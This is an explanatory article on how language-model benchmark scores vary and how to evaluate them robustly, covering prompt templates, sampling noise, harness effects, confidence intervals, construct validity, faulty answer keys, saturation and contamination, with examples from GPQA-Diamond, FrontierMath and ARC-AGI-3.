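# Robust Evaluation of Language Models: Requirements, Metrics and Probabilistic Benchmarking

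## What a benchmark score is and why it varies

A language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that people use to estimate how well a model does some kind of work. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, companies compare the scores when they choose one, and government institutes use them to judge how dangerous a model could be if misused. The usual score is the percentage of items (individual questions or tasks) that the model got right.

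That percentage is an estimate, and measuring the same model again will often give a different result. Robust evaluation means trying to find out how much scores vary, why they vary, and which conclusions hold despite that variation.

### From an item to a score

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of new models, uses GPQA-Diamond in *Why benchmarking is hard* to show how much can vary even in a simple benchmark. GPQA-Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

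A benchmark score depends first on which questions were chosen. The 198 questions are a small selection from all the hard science questions that experts could have written, and a different selection would have been somewhat easier or harder for any given model. Each question counts for about half a percentage point, so replacing ten questions that a model answers correctly with ten that it gets wrong would lower its score by about five points.

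The evaluation software then inserts each item into a prompt template, the fixed wording and format around the question. Epoch AI found a different template in each of four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond. Two of the templates begin with an instruction to end the response with a line containing the word "Answer" and a letter. Of those two, only the one in OpenAI's simple-evals also asks for step-by-step reasoning. When Epoch AI tried different templates and sampling settings on one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that range was not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much in repeated tests with the same template.

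Wording does have its own effect, though, which a larger experiment can separate from chance. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models seven wordings of each question, all with the same meaning, and collected five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions, the disagreement rate was 6.6% across repeats and 17.2% across wordings.

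Next the model generates its answer, a process that directly involves chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely fragments. The same prompt can therefore produce a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred models, measured this effect by running each model three times on every benchmark and changing only the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The exceptions tended to be small benchmarks. On one with 100 questions, the standard deviation across runs averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2.

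At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely fragment (greedy decoding), so every run should give the same answer. But Faghih and colleagues still saw correctness change between repeated greedy runs in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. Computers round when they add up long lists of numbers, and the rounding can depend on the hardware, the numerical precision and the number of requests the machine processes together. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly equally likely fragments the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *Dating the Model* (2026) identifies another cause. Some systems insert the current date into hidden instructions before the user's prompt, so the model receives slightly different input when the same test is run on another day.

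A grader then marks the answer. For multiple choice, the grader is typically a short program that searches the text for a letter in the expected format. Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in any other form, and under that rule Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA-Diamond over 16 runs, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. Its score therefore depends on both its knowledge of science and whether it follows the format. To grade free-form answers, evaluators often use a second language model, called a judge. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) regraded two pairs of models with a different judge, which hardly changed the gap within one pair but reversed the order of the other.

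Another scoring method ignores the written answer and treats the option the model finds most probable as its choice. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) compared the effects of scoring method, option order and prompt format. Twelve open models answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice items under 26 combinations of the three, always with greedy decoding. One model, gemma4-31b, scored between 31% and 89%, and even the most stable model's score varied by more than 18 points. The scoring method made the largest difference and the order of the options the smallest. Epoch AI's six-point range is much narrower, but Epoch AI varied only the template and the sampling settings, on a single model that reasons at length before it answers. Much of Parupudi's range probably comes from the switch between written answers and probabilities.

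The last step is to average the results, counting each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. A model that gets 139 of 198 questions right scores 70.2%.

### The test setup

The software and hardware between the evaluator and the model add variation that can't be attributed to any single step. Many evaluators reach a model through a company that hosts it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts and found that results differed between hosts for every model. Some hosts cut answers off early or returned nothing. One host never received the correct setting for how long the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

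The setup matters even more for agents, models that take many actions in sequence. Their harness, the program that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions, also determines what information the model keeps from earlier steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose score reflects how few actions a model needs compared with people. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older moves instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

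OpenAI has a stake in that result, but ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, later measured a similar effect. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported that the newer model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 98.6% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features, at the same reasoning effort. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because it considers how models compare through one minimal interface a separate question from how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it.

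Readers can rarely reconstruct these choices afterwards. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% accuracy on GPQA-Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI obtained 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to the settings but cannot tell which ones, because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature. Such a large gap is not typical, and Epoch AI later found that developers' scores on this benchmark match independent ones. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record the model version, host, prompt templates and scoring configuration along with the results. The network's ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan.

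Biderman and colleagues sort this variation into three kinds, which *GYROval* (2026) restates: variation from the sample of items, variation from run to run, and variation from structural choices such as the prompt and the scoring method. More items and more runs reduce the first two kinds but not the third, because a thousand runs with one template give a precise score for that template only. *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports intervals that account for the choice of its 225 short scenarios but, as its developers state, not for rewording. The intervals therefore understate the total uncertainty in a score.

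### Standard errors, intervals and coverage

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 items correctly. Another 100 items of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score, perhaps 77% or 84%. The standard error is the standard deviation of the score over many such repetitions. Evaluators rarely repeat the measurement enough to measure this directly, so they estimate it from the data they have. Here the estimate is 4 percentage points. If the model's true accuracy were 80%, about two thirds of repetitions would score between 76% and 84%.

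A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from about 72% to 88%. The 95% describes the procedure, not any single interval. If evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true accuracy.

A range that holds the true value with 95% probability is called a 95% credible interval, though many people read the confidence interval this way. Computing a credible interval requires a prior, which states how plausible each possible accuracy was before the test. With a prior that treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 80 right answers out of 100 give a 95% credible interval from about 71% to 87%. This is nearly the same as the confidence interval, but the two can differ a good deal when there are few items or the score is close to 0% or 100%.

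Coverage is the share of repetitions in which an interval contains the true value. Measuring it requires knowing the true value, so statisticians use simulated data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, picked true accuracies at random, generated test results from them, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the standard 95% confidence interval had a coverage of 92.5%, a shortfall that cannot be detected from a single benchmark result.

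### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

These definitions all depend on what counts as a repetition. In the example, each repetition used new items. If an evaluator instead reran the model on the same 100 items, the scores would usually vary less, because the mix of easy and hard items would stay the same.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two effects by writing the mark on item *i* as

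*sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is the average mark the model would get on item *i* over infinitely many runs, and *εᵢ* is the chance deviation on one run. If a model solves an item in seven runs out of ten, *xᵢ* is 0.7, and *εᵢ* is +0.3 after a success and −0.7 after a failure. Between-item variance is the variation of *xᵢ* across items, and within-item variance is the variation of *εᵢ* across runs on the same item.

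A February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), uses this difference to define two quantities that a score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is the model's expected accuracy on exactly the items in the benchmark, which is the average of *xᵢ* over those items. Generalized accuracy is its expected accuracy on all the potential items similar to them.

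The same percentage can estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but with different uncertainty. An evaluator who runs a model hundreds of times on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond can determine its benchmark accuracy almost exactly, because the only source of uncertainty is within-item variance, which averages out. Generalized accuracy stays uncertain however many runs there are, because the 198 questions are a limited sample of those the benchmark could have included. In a web announcement under the report's title, NIST points out that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Whether one of them is "better" then depends on which quantity is meant. If a report gives "74%, plus or minus 2" without naming the quantity, readers can't tell whether the 2 accounts for the choice of questions.

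Whether benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy is the right quantity depends on how the score will be used. A firm that compares two versions of a model on its own fixed acceptance test may need only benchmark accuracy. Most readers also want to know how the model would do on other questions. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, says that "we almost never care about those particular items" and that people report the number because they expect it to generalize. Anyone who cites a GPQA-Diamond score as evidence of skill in science is relying on generalized accuracy. Miller calls the larger population of questions hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Nobody drew the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions at random from a list of all such questions, so an interval for generalized accuracy is only as reliable as the assumption that the unseen questions resemble these.

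### Models A and B

Models can also reach the same average in different ways. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, but their results on individual questions were more consistent in one set. In a more extreme, hypothetical example, two models take a 200-item benchmark. Model A answers each item correctly with probability 0.7, independently across items and runs. On every run, Model B answers the same 140 items correctly and fails the other 60. Both have an expected score of 70%, but later calculations will distinguish them.

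## Whether a benchmark measures what it claims to measure

Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy both describe how well a model performs on items like those in the benchmark. People who cite a score usually want to make a broader claim, such as that the model can reason or is free of social bias. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports such claims. The term comes from psychology, where researchers use people's answers to questions to infer things they can't observe directly, such as personality traits.

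### Kinds of evidence for validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) lists several parts of construct validity. An evaluator can judge three of them largely by reading the benchmark's items.

A benchmark has face validity if it looks, at first sight, like a test of the ability it claims to measure. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, has face validity as a test of multi-step mathematical reasoning because the problems plainly take several steps to solve. Content validity is whether the items cover every important aspect of the ability. A benchmark built from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, lacks content validity. The people who set AIME choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so the benchmark leaves out arithmetic with large numbers, which is hard for language models. Ecological validity is whether the task resembles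 real use. Turning a plain-English request into a database query does, because people ask models to do this. One task in the BIG-Bench Hard collection has a model pick, from eleven options, the shape that a snippet of drawing code would produce, which users rarely request.

The other three parts require comparing scores. Predictive validity is whether a score predicts later or real-world performance. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 models on four established benchmarks of common sense and on eight other tasks that require implicit reasoning about social situations, time, the physical world or meaning in context. The benchmark scores consistently predicted results on only a narrow subset of the eight other tasks.

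Convergent validity is whether tests of the same ability agree, and discriminant validity is whether tests of different abilities agree less. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains these ideas with the mathematics benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should tend to be above average on the other. But if MATH scores correlated just as strongly with scores on a history trivia test, they would be evidence of some general ability to do well on benchmarks, not of mathematical skill in particular.

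### Repeatable but invalid

Measurement reliability is how closely a benchmark's results agree when someone repeats the measurement. It is separate from validity, because a benchmark can be perfectly repeatable and still not measure what it claims to measure.

One item in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A model with a gender stereotype may choose John, but Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that a model that reasons badly may choose him too. Suppose a model has no such stereotype but gets 30 of 100 similar items wrong through bad reasoning, and makes the same mistakes on every run. Its accuracy is 70% with no variation between runs, but anyone who attributes the missing 30 points to bias is wrong. Adding more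 items of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval, but the score would still mix bias with reasoning.

Yi-34B-Chat's below-chance score on GPQA-Diamond mixed its knowledge of science with its ability to follow the answer format. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also point out in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that a benchmark can return the same score each time while missing much of the ability it is supposed to cover.

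### Comparing labels with scores

Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models similarly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety properties such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They grouped the benchmarks by what their developers said they measured, ranked the models on each one, and calculated how closely the rankings matched for every pair of benchmarks. They left out eight benchmarks, four because the best models scored too close to the middling ones and four because of problems with answer formats.

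The ability benchmarks appeared to have good convergent validity but poor discriminant validity. Two reasoning benchmarks usually ranked the models similarly, but the rankings from a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark were often just as similar. Only the summarization rankings differed from the rest. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. Among those labelled as measuring bias or refusal, the correlation between two rankings was frequently close to zero or negative. Benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) did measure different things, as their developers intended, since models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

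The scoring format often mattered more than the label. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues used format and label to predict how closely two benchmarks' rankings would match. Sharing a format (multiple choice, exact match or grading by a judge) had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a label. BBQ accuracy also correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so a model that reasons better may appear less biased.

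Correlations like these alone can't show which benchmarks are invalid. If models differ mainly in overall strength, every ability benchmark will rank them similarly, even if each one measures the ability it is named for. Desai and colleagues did not control for overall strength. Two bias benchmarks may also disagree because "bias" covers several things. The BBQ result is more convincing than the general pattern because the items themselves suggest the same explanation.

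### How developers justify their benchmarks

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often developers supply evidence of validity when they publish a benchmark. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189, then used a language model to screen titles and abstracts, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers checked those papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

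Developers defined what they were trying to measure for 78.2% of the benchmarks. Bean and colleagues report that 47.8% of those definitions are contested, although the counts in their appendix (225 contested, 203 widely agreed) would put the share slightly above half. Developers offered some evidence of validity for 53.4% of the benchmarks, and used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results for 16.0%. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Developers built 12.3% of the benchmarks entirely from datasets that were easy to get.

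Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the phenomenon, state what the definition leaves out, and measure any components separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. If answers must follow a strict format, test separately whether models can follow it.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task, for example by random sampling from a defined range of possible items.
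4. When reusing an older dataset, state its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination, the presence of test items in training data, for instance by keeping some items private.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models, and report the uncertainty of each main score.
7. Analyse the models' errors, and check whether they come from lacking the ability or from something else.
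8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity by explaining how the task and metric follow from the definition and why they matter in real applications.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K as an example. Its developers wrote the problems from scratch, described the task clearly and reported results over several runs, but did not analyse errors. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of solving school mathematics problems. They are less comfortable treating it as a test of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and nobody has measured how much each skill contributes.

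The review covers papers only up to 2024, so it can't show whether practice has improved since. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. Reviewers also often disagreed. Two reviewers independently assessed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged a moderate 0.524, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was much lower for some of the main figures. On whether a paper defined its phenomenon, the two reviewers gave the same answer 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, for a score of 0.073. The scores were 0.317 for contested definitions and 0.305 for evidence of validity. The review's percentages for these three questions are therefore rough. Reviewers should find it easier to agree on whether developers ran a statistical test, but Bean and colleagues give no agreement score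 for that question.

### Estimating abilities from many scores

Kearns, who also worked on the review, tried to put numbers on construct validity in a master's thesis at Oxford. The approach starts from the latent factor model, which psychologists use to analyse questionnaires. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, plus an error:

*bᵢⱼ = Lᵢ₁f₁ⱼ + Lᵢ₂f₂ⱼ + … + eᵢⱼ*

Here *bᵢⱼ* is the score of model *j* on test *i*, and *f₁ⱼ* is the model's level of ability 1. The loading *Lᵢ₁* is how strongly the test depends on that ability. The error *eᵢⱼ* covers effects specific to the test, such as an awkward answer format. The abilities and loadings can't be observed directly, so a program searches for the values that best reproduce the correlations among the scores. Tests of the same ability should have high loadings on the same factor (convergent validity), and other tests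 should have lower loadings on it (discriminant validity).

Kearns argues that this model needs adapting for language models, because larger ones do better at almost everything. A factor that looks like general ability might only reflect size. The first adaptation therefore lets every ability depend on the model's number of parameters *n*, the adjustable values inside it:

*f₁ⱼ = w₁ log nⱼ + ε₁ⱼ*

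The weight *w₁* describes how fast the ability grows with size, and *ε₁ⱼ* is the part that size does not explain.

The second adaptation changes the scale of the scores. Accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, flat near the level of random guessing, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. A straight-line model fits such a curve badly, so Kearns replaces each score *b* with a transformed score. Leaving out two constants that shift and stretch the scale, it is

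*b′ = log[(b − c) / (1 − b)]*

where *c* is the accuracy expected from guessing. On a four-option test *c* is 0.25, and moving from 90% to 95% then counts nearly three times as much as moving from 60% to 65%.

The data are public leaderboard scores for 4,395 open language models on 19 multiple-choice subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. Kearns fitted the statistical model with and without each adaptation. Every fit used five abilities, because a test that compares the real scores with random data had suggested that number.

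With neither adaptation, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks share. With both, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns associates these three roughly with simple counting and parsing, common-sense judgement, and keeping track of things over several steps, and concludes that the single dominant factor was a stand-in for model size. The other results make that conclusion doubtful. Changing the scale of the scores, without any information about size, gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so most of the split came from the change of scale. All three factors also still correlated with size afterwards.

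Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict results on a subtask left out of the analysis. For each of the 19 subtasks, Kearns fitted the method to the lowest 80% of scores and used it to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that summarizes the scores without allowing for test-specific error, and 3.561 for predictions from model size alone. The new method beat the existing one on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the gap between their average errors came from one subtask.

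The analysis treats all questions within a subtask as equally hard. It also treats the models on the leaderboard as a sample from a stable population, which Kearns acknowledges is questionable because developers choose which models to release and the field changes quickly. The analysis finds factors first and names them afterwards, whereas a stricter test would specify the abilities in advance. Every subtask is multiple choice and fairly artificial. The results are evidence about how these 19 subtasks group together, but they can't establish that a group should be called "reasoning", for example, or that the ability carries over to ordinary work.

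### Whose mix of items

Even if every item is a good test of something, the average depends on how many items there are of each kind. The usual score gives each of *n* items the same weight:

*score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, with every wᵢ = 1/n*

Weighting all items equally suits a user whose tasks come in the same proportions as the benchmark's. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, argue that the proportions generally differ. They give the example of a 12-item benchmark with seven mathematics items, on which the model that is best at mathematics ranks first.

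The mix of items in a benchmark can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model solves all seven mathematics items and two of the other five, while a second solves three mathematics items and all five others. The first scores 75% and the second 67%. For a user whose work is one-fifth mathematics, the expected scores are 52% for the first model and 89% for the second. For generalized accuracy, the weights given to each type of item determine which wider population of items the score describes.

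Items can also overlap. If ten items all depend on adding two numbers correctly, a model that can't add fails all ten, and the benchmark counts one weakness ten times. To look for such overlap, Siska and colleagues recorded which models succeeded on each item in four benchmarks. They shuffled each model's results among the items, which keeps the model's average the same but removes any link between items. The items' real patterns of success and failure were more alike than the shuffled ones, though not on every measure of similarity. In ANLI, a benchmark of logical inference between sentences, items with similar results often shared a cause of failure, such as the need for arithmetic, even when their wording had little in common.

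Siska and colleagues then grouped items with similar results and changed their weights, for example by counting only one representative item from each group. In comparisons of up to 14 models, some models moved as many as five places in the rankings. These rankings are out of date because the models are from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 2, but changing the weights can also change the rankings in any other benchmark with overlapping items.

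They also tried 100,000 sets of random weights. The top two models on ANLI changed places in about half of them, while reversals almost never happened on CNN/Daily Mail, a benchmark of news summaries. These weights favour no particular kind of item, and the calculation is the same as a standard estimate of sampling error called the Bayesian bootstrap, so a reversal in half the draws means the two models were practically tied. The five-place moves are better evidence that the mix of items matters. No set of weights is right for everyone, but users can count how often each kind of task comes up in their own work and weight the items to match.

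### Whether prediction is enough

Some evaluators may think it unnecessary to ask which abilities a benchmark measures. For example, a bank that wants a model to sort customer emails can check whether a benchmark score predicts how well models sort them. If it does, the bank doesn't need to decide whether the benchmark measures "reasoning".

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested benchmarks this way in *Gold vs. Translation*, without assuming any hidden ability. Evaluators often machine-translate MMLU, a broad English multiple-choice exam, to test models in other languages. Thellmann and colleagues examined whether scores on the translations predict scores on seven question sets originally written in Estonian, Lithuanian, Swedish, Danish or Norwegian. For 29 models, they first predicted the native-language score from the model's size and its score on a reading test in that language.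 They then added the translated MMLU score as a predictor and measured how much more of the variation in native-language scores this explained.

For a set of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing questions, the translated exam explained a further 12.8% of the variation. For the Danish citizenship test it explained only a further 0.9%, even though the two tests ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Most of that agreement arose because strong models do well on both. For questions about Swedish people and events there was no significant improvement, but those were the only questions without answer options, so the format may be partly responsible. Four of the seven comparisons passed every robustness check, two passed some of them, and one showed no significant effect.

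A score can therefore be useful without being tied to a named ability, provided that someone has measured the outcome it is supposed to predict. For outcomes that nobody has measured yet, an evaluator has to know what the benchmark's items require in order to guess whether the score will be informative. Thellmann and colleagues found, for example, that translated MMLU generally predicted best where the native questions covered similar subjects. A benchmark's label is a poor substitute for knowing what its items require. The "common sense" benchmarks that Gevers and Daelemans tested did not predict all eight of their tasks, although someone relying on the name would have expected them to.

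Predictions from benchmark scores can also become unreliable. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that when developers repeatedly select models by their benchmark scores, the scores may rise without any broad improvement in ability. A correlation that holds among today's models might then disappear among models tuned to the benchmark. The bank can detect this if it keeps comparing scores with its own results on emails. A government institute that uses a score to judge how a model would behave in a situation that has never occurred has no such results, so it has to rely on an argument about what the benchmark measures.

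## Correct questions, enough difficulty and unseen test data

A benchmark can test the right ability and still produce a misleading score. The answer key may have mistakes, the leading models may already solve nearly every item, or their training data may have included the answers. Other people also need to know how the evaluator ran the test and be able to repeat it.

### Correct answer keys

A wrong answer key costs points to any model that answers correctly. Suppose that a share *e* of the keys is wrong, spread evenly over easy and hard items, and that a model never happens to give the mistaken answer. If its true accuracy is *p*, its expected score is

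*score = p(1 − e)*

If a fifth of the answer keys are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 76%, and one with 85% scores 68%. Their ranking doesn't change, but the gap shrinks from ten points to eight. A perfect model would score only 80%, which readers might mistake for the limit of what models can do.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, shows that expert vetting doesn't prevent such errors. Mathematicians wrote and checked the problems, many of which would take a researcher hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The human review that followed found more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338. In Tier 4, the hardest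 part, it corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed 7. Digital Applied (2026) reports that every model's score then rose while the rankings stayed similar, which is roughly what the formula predicts.

The most direct way to check an answer key is to have a second expert solve each item without seeing it. A cheaper way is to look for items where strong models agree with each other but not with the key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem that contained a wording mistake, and several models had been correctly answering the question as worded. Programming benchmarks usually use tests instead of a key, and these can be wrong too. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, had tests that rejected working solutions.

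*Position* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 672 programming benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and found that about 46% had gone through no quality check, such as manual review or running the code. The paper gives the total as 572 in some places, so some of its percentages may come from an earlier count.

### Difficulty that separates the models

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues measured this on 60 text benchmarks by comparing the gap between the best score, *s₁*, and the fifth-best, *s₅*, with the uncertainty in that gap:

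*R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE*

*saturation index = exp(−R²)*

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. They found an index of at least 0.7, which they call high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

That count depends heavily on how they calculated the standard error. The usual formula divides by the number of items, *n*. Akhtar and colleagues divided by the square root of *n* so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate:

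*SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}*

For a 400-item benchmark on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth 88%, the study's formula gives an index of 0.84, but the usual formula, which divides by *n*, gives 0.03. When the researchers tried the usual formula on all 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same category out of five, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of whether half of them are saturated.

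Akhtar and colleagues also found that older benchmarks and those with fewer items tend to be more saturated. The link with size arises partly because the index is calculated using *n*. The simple trend with age was modest and not statistically significant.

A high index can also mean that a test is too hard, because the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models is tiny when every model scores near zero. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games, began this way. Every leading model scored below 1% at its launch in March 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*), but one scored 100% eight months later.

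| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness with the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July scores and the 100% come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

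FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted somewhat longer. The best score rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). In between, GPT-5 Pro reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. Some of the later rise came from the corrected keys. GPT-6 Astra achieved the final score by solving 40 of the 41 private problems, so a better model could solve only one more.

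### Items the model has not seen

Contamination, where test data appears in a model's training data, lets the model recall answers it could not have worked out. Cao and colleagues found that the developers of 79.8% of programming benchmarks had not considered contamination.

One check is to write new items of the same kind from material published too recently for the model to have learned it. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version. OpenAI built a second version, covering June to August 2026, because of concerns that exposure to old vulnerabilities had affected the results, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 39% on the second version, according to noze's analysis of the release, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*.

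The 61-point drop suggests contamination but doesn't show how much, because the new vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit. To separate the two causes, an evaluator could test both versions on a model trained before any of the vulnerabilities became public. That model could not have memorized either set, so any drop in its score would have to come from difficulty. However, a model that old may be too weak to solve anything.

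Another check compares a model's scores on items that its developer could have seen with its scores on items the developer could not have seen. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to a large part of it, while Epoch AI withholds the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the accessible problems in Tiers 1–3 and 42% of the withheld ones. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the 28 accessible problems and 55% of the 20 withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. The Tier 4 result is the opposite of what contamination would produce, but with so few problems, the comparison could only have detected a very large effect.

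Developers can also mark their test files with a unique string of characters so that companies collecting training data can find and exclude those files. This depends on the companies' cooperation and fails when someone copies a question without the string.

### A documented setup that others can rerun

ARC-AGI-3 also shows that saturation can depend on the test setup. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. With the developer's memory features, scores ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%, so the benchmark barely separated the levels. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

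When scores are reported without their harnesses, people end up comparing results that aren't comparable. ARC Prize's results page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, although the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapted one. With the standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for declaring the start of the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the higher score.

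Using the same harness for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, either, because the harness may suit one company's model better. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize's standard harness used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models, without features that Anthropic's connection offered. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, which at least lets readers see how much the scores depend on the choice.

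Someone outside the team can check whether a setup is documented well enough by trying to reproduce a published score. They need the code, the exact prompt, the model settings and any limits on time or tools. Epoch AI publishes its FrontierMath prompt, which allows the model to run Python code and sets a limit of one million tokens (fragments of text) per problem. ARC Prize publishes its code and a replay of each ARC-AGI-3 game. Cao and colleagues found that 38.2% of programming benchmarks left out essential information such as the prompts, and 80% provided no logs. Without such information, teams that get different scores for the same model, as Anthropic and Epoch AI did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, may never find out why.

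Even careful documentation can fall behind practice. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, yet the published runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,332 and $49,791. According to the policy, each score comes from one run. With the standard harness, Astra scored higher with reasoning turned off (35.2%) than at low effort (17.5%), and one run at each setting isn't enough to tell whether this unexpected result was due to chance.

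### Grading the benchmarks

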